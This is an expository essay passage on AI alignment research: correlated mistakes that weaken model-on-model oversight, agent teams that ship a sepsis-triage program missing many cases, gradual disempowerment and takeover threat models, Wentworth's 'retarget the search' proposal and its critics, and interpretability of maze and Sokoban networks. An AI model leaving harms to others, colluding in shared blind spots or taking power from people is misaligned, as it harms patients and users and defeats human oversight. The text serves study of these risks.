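Copies of one model have the same weights, so an input that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. If a thousand of Barnett's lunar landers came down over the same red crater, they would all land in it, though none has a goal. High error-incoherence in a test suggests that copies answering the same question will often make different mistakes, but it provides little evidence about how they would respond to a rare trigger that was not in the test.

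Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, found a trigger of this kind in a one-sentence warning. Groups of 50 GPT-based agents chose between two roads after receiving a routing tip. When they were also warned that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched. Agents based on two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road.

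In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

A related experiment shows how tests of single agents can miss the problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete. Each agent's prompt included a number, which was either the same for the whole group or different for each member. Across all the groups, the two conditions used the same prompts. With a model called Sol, agents requested the option labelled A almost equally often in both conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. But groups with a shared number completed 5.12 jobs on average, while groups with different numbers completed 7.25. Gemini showed a similar effect, but Haiku agents always chose A, whatever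 the numbers.

### Different models with similar mistakes

An obvious precaution is to have a different company's model check the work. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of the errors get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, then $0.1^2 + 0.5\times0.1\times0.9$, or 5.5%, get past both.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the mistakes of different models overlap. They started from an existing measure,

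$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, $k$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of the probabilities that the models give to each option.

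They applied it to 130 models' answers on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes overlapped. The overlap was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

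These results suggest that a second model is a weaker safeguard than it seems, but they come from questions with known answers, and the models tested are now old. More capable models also make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared mistakes can fall even as the share of mistakes they have in common grows.

### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

Agents can also fail together without making the same mistake, because each leaves a problem to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal if missed. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because catching 95% of the 28 cases among the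 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

In some runs, one agent wrote the whole program, and in others, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, all based on the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models.

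The researchers used another model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these three things less often than single agents. In a statistical analysis covering all five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 percentage points, but it fell to 4 when the researchers controlled for these behaviours. They call the cause diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. A coding agent that works only on its assigned part of the program is following instructions, which is normally what developers want.

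The analysis is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the three behaviours and the model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. When agents built a news recommender that had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation, the teams did worse again, but diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, so an agent team's record on one task doesn't reliably predict its safety on another.

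*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people but share a resource. In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. One Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value. When each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could send messages, they achieved 30%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Many agents in the larger teams never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

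In another set, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the request, but it often ordered before the message had entered its context. When Paliskara and colleagues only reran failed attempts, the group honoured the request 45.5% of the time with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5. When the software also blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, the figures rose to 73.1% and 62.3%.

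Repetition fixed some of these failures, but removing the cause fixed many more. Both studies support the claim that failures without a wrong goal can be corrected. In a simulated clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent acting for everyone. On the sepsis task, the most reliable remedy was to appoint one coder as safety lead and have the manager write down the safety requirements. However, the researchers had to find remedies that worked, and when Srinivasan and colleagues had the agents review each other's work, the results were unreliable even if the reviewers were told to focus on safety.

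### Losses that build up without a plan

The hospital's purchasing errors cancel out because nothing favours errors in one direction. In a market, competition can favour some errors over others, so the favoured errors add up even if no AI system is aiming at the result.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way, "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI replaces most workers, companies and governments will have less reason to keep people prosperous. For example, a state funded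 by taxes on AI profits depends much less on its citizens.

Competition would drive the change. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms that keep people in charge and grow by 2% a year, and the other half from firms that hand decisions to AI and grow by 5%. After 50 years, the AI-run firms will produce 81% of the output, even if nobody wanted that result. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to have trouble stopping such a process, because companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which people would rely on to resist.

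Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that the story includes only feedback that makes things worse. It leaves out people's ability to interpret what is happening, organize and fight back, and such conflicts have redirected or reversed many past trends. This seems a fair criticism of the idea that people would slide smoothly into powerlessness. But Jedlička does not predict a safe outcome, and suggests that merely expecting very advanced AI could cause serious social upheaval. Opposition also has to succeed before people lose the economic and political power it depends on.

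The argument applies to both searching and heuristic networks. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the process. If they are right, neither avoiding internal search nor giving every searching network the intended goal would remove this danger.

### When capability outweighs incoherence

Even if Sohl-Dickstein is right that more intelligent systems tend to be less coherent, an incoherent agent can be dangerous to a weaker one. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gave the example of an early civilization of orcas. A nematode worm may be more coherent than a human, and a human may be more coherent than the first AI much smarter than people, but the worm would endanger the orcas least and the AI would endanger them most.

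The commenter argues that an AI can be dangerous without a single overriding purpose if it has preferences about how things should be and much more ability to act on them than those around it. People who build a road through an anthill destroy it even if they are disorganized and have no plans concerning ants. One suggestion in these debates is to think of competence as intelligence multiplied by coherence, so that a large gain in one can make up for a loss in the other. Nobody has a scale for doing this multiplication, but the idea explains why a fall in coherence alone is weak evidence that an AI has become less dangerous.

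The incoherence that causes accidents should also make an agent likely to fail at any complicated plan to take power from people, unless it can retry failed steps. If a plan has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the plan only 12% of the time. If it can retry each failed step once, that rises to 82%. Incoherence therefore protects people most when they would notice a failed step and could stop the agent from trying again.

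## The proposal to align a searching network by changing its goal

The alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested that if a searching network keeps its goal separate from its planning skills, people might be able to replace the goal and keep the skills. Searching networks could then be easier to make safe than heuristic ones, even though a searching network with a wrong goal can pursue it competently where a heuristic network would blunder.

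Wentworth made this case in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". He had noticed that many alignment proposals described a complicated training scheme and then added that it would work much better with excellent interpretability tools, which show what a network computes internally. He argued that with such tools, developers could drop the scheme and edit the network directly.

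### How the edit would work

The proposal assumes that the network has an internal concept of something people would be happy for it to pursue. That might be human values, what the user intends, what a human would do, or *corrigibility*, which is roughly a willingness to accept correction. Wentworth bases this assumption on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds learning about the same world will form much the same concepts. The proposal also assumes that training has given the network a general-purpose search process, which can plan for many goals.

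Developers would then take three steps:

1. Find the internal concept that matches the goal they want.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it uses that concept as its goal.

In the test level, the planner passed up chests so that it could collect all six keys. If developers change its score to count chests instead, it will find the same two routes, predict the same results, and open all three chests. It will keep its map and its skill at getting through mazes. An agent that follows the rule "go to the nearest key" has no score to replace, so its developers would have to find and rewrite the rule, along with any others that depend on it.

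This could reverse the ranking in the earlier calculation of expected harm, where the searching network was slightly worse, at 3.8 against 3.75. If better tools raised the chance of noticing its wrong aim and the chance of fixing it from 90% to 99% each, the searching network's expected harm would fall to 0.4. The heuristic network's would stay at 3.75 unless the tools helped there too.

Alignment researchers distinguish *outer alignment*, choosing a good goal, from *inner alignment*, getting the network to adopt the chosen goal. Wentworth writes that retargeting "completely and totally eliminates the inner alignment problem", because developers would set the network's goal themselves. They would still have to solve outer alignment by choosing a good goal.

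### What the proposal leaves open

Choosing the goal is harder than picking from a list of the network's concepts. Wentworth expects that developers would have to write the goal in the network's internal language, and he guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express there than "human values". Developers would probably also have to repeat the edit throughout training, starting when the search is only partly formed, so that the network doesn't become capable while it still has a wrong goal.

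Even then, Wentworth would not want to try this on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be fatal. He would prefer a goal that fails gracefully, such as one under which the network would still accept a better goal later. He presents the proposal as a baseline, a simple plan whose weak points are easy to see.

Finding the search process could be hard too. *Searching for Search*, a post from later in 2022, warns that researchers don't have a good definition of search, and that the range of possible search algorithms is much larger than the usual examples suggest. A commenter under Wentworth's post pointed out that if programmers build the search themselves and train only the world model, they will know where the search is and can assign high or low values to the concepts in the world model.

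Wentworth acknowledged in *The Plan* (2022), a yearly update on his research, that retargeting relies on "relatively strong" assumptions. But he had already suggested that it might be good news if those assumptions were false, since a network without a retargetable search isn't very dangerous if dangerous intelligence requires one.

That condition is doubtful, because a heuristic network skilled at breaking into computers could do great harm without any search. A network could also fall between the two types, with a search that works well for the goal it learned and badly for every other goal. Such a network could be as dangerous as any planner, and replacing its goal would destroy most of its ability.

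### Where the plans come from

Rohin Shah, lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, thought this kind of difficulty likely. In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah called retargeting an interesting baseline but doubted that the systems people should worry about would contain a retargetable search. Shah argued that expecting them to contain one relies on a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and that the evidence for this claim is weak.

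Shah also argued that search takes a lot of computation. A network that can perform $10^{15}$ operations cannot compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work is coming up with good plans to compare. If the key-collecting planner only considers routes that pick up all six keys, changing its goal to opening chests will make it choose the route among those that opens the most chests, which may still leave two closed.

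The earlier calculation with normally distributed plans suggests how large this effect could be. Even with perfect scoring, the best of a million random plans is only about 4.86 standard deviations better than an average one. Suppose the part of the network that suggests plans produces ones that are, on average, 5 standard deviations better than random for the old goal but no better than random for the new one. After retargeting, the network could compare a million plans and still choose one that serves the new goal less well than its average suggestion served the old one.

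Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be thinking of search as guess-and-check, and mentioned A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm for finding routes. A* builds routes outward from the start and always continues from the place $n$ with the lowest value of

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the length of the route so far and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left to the destination. The estimate is a heuristic in the older sense of the word. With a good estimate, A* can ignore most of the map.

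Shah knew the algorithm and thought it supported the objection, because the estimate has to suit the goal. Suppose A* starts at square 0 of a long corridor, and its destination changes from square 10, to the right, to square −10, to the left.

| Next square | Steps so far | Old estimate | Total with old estimate | New estimate | Total with new estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
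| −1 (left) | 1 | 11 | 12 | 9 | 10 |

With the new estimates, A* goes straight left and examines ten squares. If someone changes the destination but leaves the old estimates in place, A* starts off to the right. The total for square −10 is 10 + 20 = 30, and 19 squares on the right have lower totals, so A* examines them all before reaching it. That triples the work in a corridor, and the extra work could be far greater in a maze with many branches.

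Wentworth answered that a general method can produce the estimates. In *relaxation*, an algorithm drops some of a problem's constraints and solves the easier problem that remains. Without the rule against walking through walls, for example, the shortest route through a maze is a straight line. If the destination is 3 squares east and 4 squares north, that line is 5 squares long, by Pythagoras's theorem. The real route may be 15 squares long, but it can't be shorter than 5, because removing constraints never makes the best route longer. A* always finds the shortest route when its estimates never exceed the true distance.

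The same method works for any two points in the maze, so changing the destination automatically changes the estimates. Wentworth thinks useful estimates depend largely on the environment rather than the goal. He includes subgoals that serve almost any goal, such as acquiring resources. These would help a planner stay competent after developers changed its goal.

Relaxation shows that a search can be both guided and general, but not that training would produce one. Straight-line distance is a poor guide in a maze where the path to the exit first leads away from it, and a network that always headed for the same exit would do better to learn the maze. Shah expected that search would become much more powerful only if its estimates became much more specialized than today's.

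### The outermost call

Shah then described two kinds of system that Wentworth might have in mind. The first searches for a plan to achieve a single fixed goal, and that plan is the network's behaviour. Since the search would only ever serve one goal, Shah saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with shortcuts for that goal. The second is a larger system that uses search as a tool, with another part deciding what to search for. Wentworth had roughly this second system in mind, and Shah was puzzled about where its goal would be. Shah asked why, if developers could simply replace the part that chooses goals with a fixed goal, training wouldn't have done the same, with "reward" as the fixed goal.

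The search calls itself. To open as many chests as possible, a planner may first need a key, so it runs the same search again with the goal "reach the key". If a locked gate is in the way, it runs the search a third time with the goal "open the gate". Each run is a *call*, and the one that starts all the others is the outermost call. Wentworth would change only the outermost call's goal. If developers changed every call's goal to "open chests", the search for a way through the gate would look for chests instead, and the planner would get stuck.

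A search that solves its own subproblems must accept many goals, so training favors keeping it general. Shah agreed that a trained network might plausibly work this way, and that the objection about the amount of computation did not clearly apply to it. Shah still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role, and wasn't sure where the network's concepts would fit into the design.

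They also disagreed about humans. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult, even with complete access to the person's brain. Wentworth thought it basically possible, though the result would be quite different from a normal human. As evidence that people can plan for goals they have never had before, he cited a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. He added that most people don't use this ability much and spend most of their time acting "out of cache".

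The colleague's tasks are good evidence that people can accept new subgoals, but weaker evidence that the goal of the outermost call can be changed. He presumably found the housing because he cared about his job or the people involved, and a new assignment would not change that. A search that accepts any destination in a maze also might not be able to accept "do what the user intends", because that goal may not be expressible as a destination.

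Language models have a similar gap. A user can give a model a new task by typing it, but this doesn't change whatever makes the model follow instructions, and the model doesn't always switch to the new task. *SteerSearch* (2026) studied agents that look up information over several steps, and changed the user's question partway through. An existing agent, Search-R1, found evidence relevant to the new question but stayed focused on the original one. The researchers trained their own agent on searches in which the question changed after a random amount of work, while everything it had already found remained available, and it learned to follow the change. So a network may have to learn how to accept a new goal in the middle of a task.

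Editing a network's internals is different from changing its prompt, and it has had mixed results so far. In *Searching for Goals*, an experiment inspired by Wentworth's post, researchers could redirect a small game-playing agent toward some goals but not others.

### Retargeting a chess engine

Another commenter under Wentworth's post applied the idea to Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches through possible moves. One could tell Stockfish to keep as many pawns as possible instead of trying to win, but the commenter argued that it would then lose most of what makes it good.

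To see why, suppose each position has about 30 legal moves. Looking ten moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, means considering about 590 trillion sequences. A standard method of skipping moves that cannot affect the result reduces this to about 49 million, but only if the program always examines the best move first. Stockfish is good at guessing which moves to examine because its developers have tuned it to recognize positions that favor winning. Those guesses would be unreliable if the goal were to keep pawns, so the search would take much longer or look fewer moves ahead.

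Stockfish can also use endgame tables, which list the result of perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left. If White has a king and a pawn one step from the far side of the board, and Black has only a king, the best move according to the table is usually to advance the pawn and turn it into a queen. This wins the game, but it gives up White's only pawn. Someone would have to compute the tables from scratch for the new goal.

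The retargeted program would still have the rules of chess, and it could score a position by counting the pawns on the board. It would then be passable at keeping pawns, but bad at predicting which positions lead to losing them twenty moves later. A goal like "what the user intends" is harder to score because it involves nothing as easy to count as pawns.

The commenter thought developers can't assume that equally good shortcuts exist for the new goal, and that finding any that do would probably require a new learning process. The commenter expected such shortcuts to make a system many times faster, and compared sorting a list by trying random orders with using quicksort, a standard algorithm. For ten items, random orders would take over 3.6 million tries on average, while quicksort needs about 24 comparisons.

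But quicksort also supports Wentworth's side. A programmer can make it sort numbers upward or downward, or names alphabetically, by changing the rule for comparing two items. It is just as fast each time, because its speed comes from the structure of sorting, not from any particular order. Stockfish's endgame tables, by contrast, are specific to the goal of winning. How well a searching network would work after retargeting depends on whether its shortcuts are more like quicksort or more like the endgame tables.

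### Would a slower system be good enough?

One participant in the discussion argued that a retargeted network only has to be a good enough planner for its new goal, not the best possible one, because people with such powerful interpretability tools could probably retarget all the AI systems that mattered. Those systems would then serve human values inefficiently, "but well enough to save the day".

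The commenter who brought up Stockfish thought that even moderate competition would be a problem. The gap might be more like "I only had support vector machines and you had SGD" than a tenfold difference in efficiency. (Support vector machines are an older machine learning technique, and SGD is the training method behind modern neural networks.) A company whose network works for its original goal would then have a strong incentive not to edit it.

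Wentworth accepted that most tasks reward specialized shortcuts, but replied that highly specialized systems would not be general AI, which he considered the source of most catastrophic risk. That reply works only if general systems do their work with general methods. The commenter had pointed out that humans are general too, but build specialized tools for nearly everything they do on a large scale. A general AI could do the same, and it would face the same problem people do, because training a tool to increase something measurable is much easier than making it serve human values. Even after being retargeted, the AI would still have to align the tools it built.

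The tools might be useful even if the edit failed. Another commenter suggested using them only to read the goal. If developers saw a wrong goal forming, they could stop, adjust the training and start again, perhaps long before paying for a full training run. This avoids the Stockfish problem, since the network would learn its shortcuts along with the better goal. But the goal must be readable, which is less certain if a network has learned to hide it.

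Shah said the more complicated schemes have another advantage: they can use weaker tools. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Even if one system can show only that certain neurons in its opponent are active, it might be able to warn the judge that the opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting can't use such partial information, because developers who have found only part of the search can't safely rewire it. Wentworth agreed that this was one of the main points in dispute.

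### Pointing at a concept that changes

Even if the edit works and the planner pursues its concept of a chest, that concept might be as vague as whatever led the trained agents to go after pictures of keys. When the planner later learns that some chests are empty and others are only painted on a wall, its concept may split into several. The original edit doesn't determine which of them the search should then pursue.

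The *pointer problem* is the difficulty of using a concept inside a system to tie a goal to the right thing in the world. An *ontology shift* is a change in the system's basic concepts. Wentworth noted in his original post that a goal could stop working after such a shift unless the AI was competent enough to handle it. A commenter added that new knowledge is only one cause, since a planner that thinks of an unusual plan may also reach a situation where it is unclear whether the old concept applies. There is also a dangerous period early in training, when the network can act but has not yet learned the concept developers want to use.

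Wentworth does not think that the concept has to be perfect. In *The Plan* (2023) he argues that an approximate goal is fine if it is approximately right everywhere. Let $U$ be what people want and $\hat U$ the goal they give the search, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $x^*$ is the best plan according to $U$ and $\hat x$ is the plan the search picks, then

$$U(\hat x)\;\ge\;\hat U(\hat x)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\hat U(x^*)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;U(x^*)-2\varepsilon .$$

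The middle step holds because the search picks the plan with the highest $\hat U$. People therefore lose at most $2\varepsilon$, however many plans the search compares. As with heavy-tailed errors, the danger comes from goals that are accurate in most situations and badly wrong in a few.

Developers would therefore need a translation between the network's concepts and their own that stays accurate in unusual situations, and current methods do not provide one. Wentworth gives the example of ROME, a technique for editing single facts in a language model, which can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. He says these edits are not very robust, partly because the pieces of the network they change are usually involved in several unrelated concepts. He thinks researchers keep guessing what a network's natural units are when they should be discovering them.

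*The Plan* (2025) still has retargeting the search as the final step, and it identifies understanding natural abstraction as the main obstacle. Wentworth's most convincing example of a natural abstraction is a gas in a box. The molecules collide so chaotically that, after a short time, even a superintelligence could use only the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules to predict their motion. Any mind that studied the gas would therefore find these three concepts useful. But he calls the question of how networks represent such concepts internally "wide open".

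Human values may be less like a gas. A commenter there argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, so an AI with a different kind of mind might have no natural use for them. Large language models learn a lot about both from human writing. However, predicting what people write about love is a weaker test than saying what love requires in a situation nobody has written about, and a strong search could produce many such situations.

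### Other people could change the goal too

If developers can easily replace a network's goal, so can anyone else who has the weights and the same tools. A thief could give the network a new goal, such as breaking into hospitals' computers, and it would keep all its planning skill. If the developers had published the weights, no theft would be necessary. A company or government could also choose a goal that served itself at everyone else's expense, and the network would pursue that goal just as well.

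If a network's skills are tied to its original goal, as in the Stockfish example, a thief who replaces the goal will get a much weaker system and may have to pay for a lot of new training. The more completely Wentworth's second assumption holds, the weaker this protection is, and the more the safety of a retargeted network depends on who can access its weights.

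## A maze network and a Sokoban network examined from inside

Wentworth's proposal depends on people being able to find and change a goal inside a network. Researchers have looked for goals and plans in two small networks trained by reinforcement learning. One moves a mouse through mazes toward cheese, and the other plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The maze network behaves as if it has several competing drives, while the Sokoban network runs something close to a search.

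### A mouse with more than one goal

Langosco and colleagues trained the maze network for their study of goal misgeneralization. It has 3.5 million weights and takes a small image of the whole maze as input. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated mazes. The network received 10 points each time it reached the cheese, which was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

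In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied how this network behaves when the cheese is away from the corner. They tested it in 5,239 mazes with a "decision square", where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In others it headed for the corner, and in a few it reached neither.

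Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was close to the corner, a few steps from the decision square, or close to that square in a straight line. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

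The effect of straight-line distance is surprising. If the network plans a route, only the number of steps should matter, because cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away. If seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse go for it, the network fits shard theory's picture of drives that depend on context. Alex Turner, who helped to propose that theory, supervised the project. But the evidence for this effect is thin. A model that left out the straight-line distance still made correct predictions 81.7% of the time. In a comparison of 13 networks, each trained with a different area for the cheese, this distance had no weight in three and the opposite effect in one.

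A single goal might also explain much of the behaviour. For example, a mouse that valued being near the corner, placed extra value on cheese and cared less about later rewards would go for the cheese only when it was close enough. So the statistics show that the network's choices depend on context, but they can't show whether it has two goals or one complicated one.

### Cheese that isn't there

The network processes the image in layers. Each layer produces many *channels*, which are grids of numbers, called *activations*, that roughly line up with the maze. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels and found 11 that had high activations where the cheese was.

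To test whether the channels affect the network's moves, they replaced the activations in all 11 with those from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the 11% figure should be close to zero.

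A finer test was less favourable. The researchers measured the average change in the network's move probabilities across all the open squares in 30 mazes. The change was 1.26% when the new activations came from a random maze and 0.88% when they came from a random maze with its cheese in the same place, so most of the effect remained when the cheese's position stayed the same. For 11 other channels picked at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than they expected, and suggest that they may have chosen channels that have a large influence in general.

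They then raised a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But the edit worked less well the farther the target was from the route to the top-right corner, and the mouse sometimes ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

To measure this, they took the shortest route to a target square and calculated

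$$P_{\text{path}}=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that the network makes the right move at step $i$. The result is a typical probability per step. On 13-by-13 mazes it averaged 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These numbers are less impressive than they look, because a mouse that makes the right move 70% of the time will follow a ten-step route without any deviation only about 3% of the time (though it may wander and still arrive).

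Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Mini and colleagues therefore describe the network's goals as redundant and distributed, yet retargetable.

They also changed many activations at once. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and called the difference between the two sets of activations the "cheese vector". To get a "top-right vector", they compared a maze with a version in which the mouse could get farther into the top-right corner.

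| Edit | Effect at decision squares |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to go for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect on going for the cheese |
| Add the top-right vector | More likely to go to the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No less likely to go to the corner |

Reversing the vectors did not have the opposite effect, as it should have if they controlled how strongly the network pursues each goal. Subtracting the cheese vector often produced the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the image. The vector also worked in a different maze, but only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

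These results suggest that the cheese edits change the network's information about where the cheese is without changing its goal. Wentworth wants to make the network pursue a different kind of thing, which is harder. The top-right vector could do this, but it could instead give the network false information about how far into the corner it can go.

All the cheese in these mazes looks the same, so the experiments can't show which of its features the network responds to. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mazes in which the goal is an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. There are three colours and four shapes, and some mazes contain a distractor object that gives no reward. Researchers can then ask whether an agent has learned to go to red things or to crosses, which is similar to the question about the red doors.

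### A network that improves when it waits

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled room. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make the level impossible to solve. The network earns 10 points for solving a level and 1 point for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 points for every step.

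Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design in 2019. They used *model-free* reinforcement learning, meaning they gave the network no model of the game and no search code. The network still rivalled programs with built-in planning. Its solve rate rose by 4.7% when they showed it the opening position ten times before letting it move.

Researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, trained their own version and made it public. *Pacing Outside the Box: RNNs Learn to Plan in Sokoban* reports that the agent often walks in circles before it touches a box. When the researchers gave it extra time to compute at the start of a level, 75% of the circles in the first five steps disappeared. The agent had apparently learned to walk in circles to gain time to compute.

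Their post calls the network a mesa-optimizer. A commenter asked how they knew it was using the extra time to search, since it might just be analysing the current position more thoroughly, as a network with more layers would. Behavioural tests could not easily answer this, so researchers had to look inside the network.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did so with a separately trained network of the same design. They counted an agent as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and used them in choosing its actions. To look for plans, they trained *probes*, simple statistical models that predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted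 the agent's own movements.

The probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board. The researchers drew the predictions as arrows, which mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the network first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the plan kept getting more accurate, which answers the commenter's question fairly well.

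Bush and colleagues also checked that the plans affect behaviour. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, then added vectors from the probes to the activations to erase the short route from the agent's plan and start the long one. The agent then solved the level by walking the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. When the route involved pushing a box, the edits worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random vectors of about the same size worked in at most 34% of cases.

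*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied the agent-movement probes to new Sokoban networks. A four-layer model had a more complete plan at the first step than a two-layer model, but the two-layer model caught up over the next few steps, and the two solved almost the same share of levels. The two-layer model seems to make up for planning less per step by continuing the same computation at later steps.

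### The planning algorithm step by step

Probes can show that a plan exists without showing how the network makes it. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) worked out much of the procedure from the weights of FAR AI's network. The network has three layers with 32 channels each and runs through all three layers three times before every move. It keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can continue a plan it has already started.

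The network stores its plan in *path channels*. Each of the simplest channels represents one direction of movement for either a box or the agent. If the "box right" channel has a high activation at some square, the network plans to push a box right from there. A route is therefore stored as a trail of high activations.

When a level begins, the first weights to process the image detect boxes, targets and the agent, and start short trails next to them. Trails from boxes run forward in the direction of the push, while trails from targets run backward to the squares a box could come from.

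Other weights then lengthen the trails by one square at a time. Going straight is the default because the weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning. These weights amount to a simple model of the game, in which an object that moves right ends up one square to the right. (The conference version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, calls them "part of a learned transition model".)

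Walls and other obstacles put negative values in the path channels, and these values stop the trail. The negative values also spread back along the trail, through the same weights that lengthened it, and weaken it back to the last junction, where the network can switch to another direction. In one level, a trail went up from a junction, turned right and ran into a wall. The trail then faded back to the junction, and the search continued along a different route that reached the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

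When two routes are open, the channels for different directions suppress each other at each square, so a small lead grows until only one direction is left. Suppose "down" starts at an activation of 1.0 and "right" at 0.9, and in every round each loses half of the other's value. In the third round, "right" loses all of its remaining activation, while "down" still has about 0.29.

| Round | Down | Right |
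|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.29 | below 0 |

These numbers are invented. In the real network, each direction also strengthens itself, so the winner doesn't fade. Taufeeque and colleagues call this mechanism "winner takes all". In a level with two equally good routes, they cut the connections between "down" and "right", and both routes stayed active.

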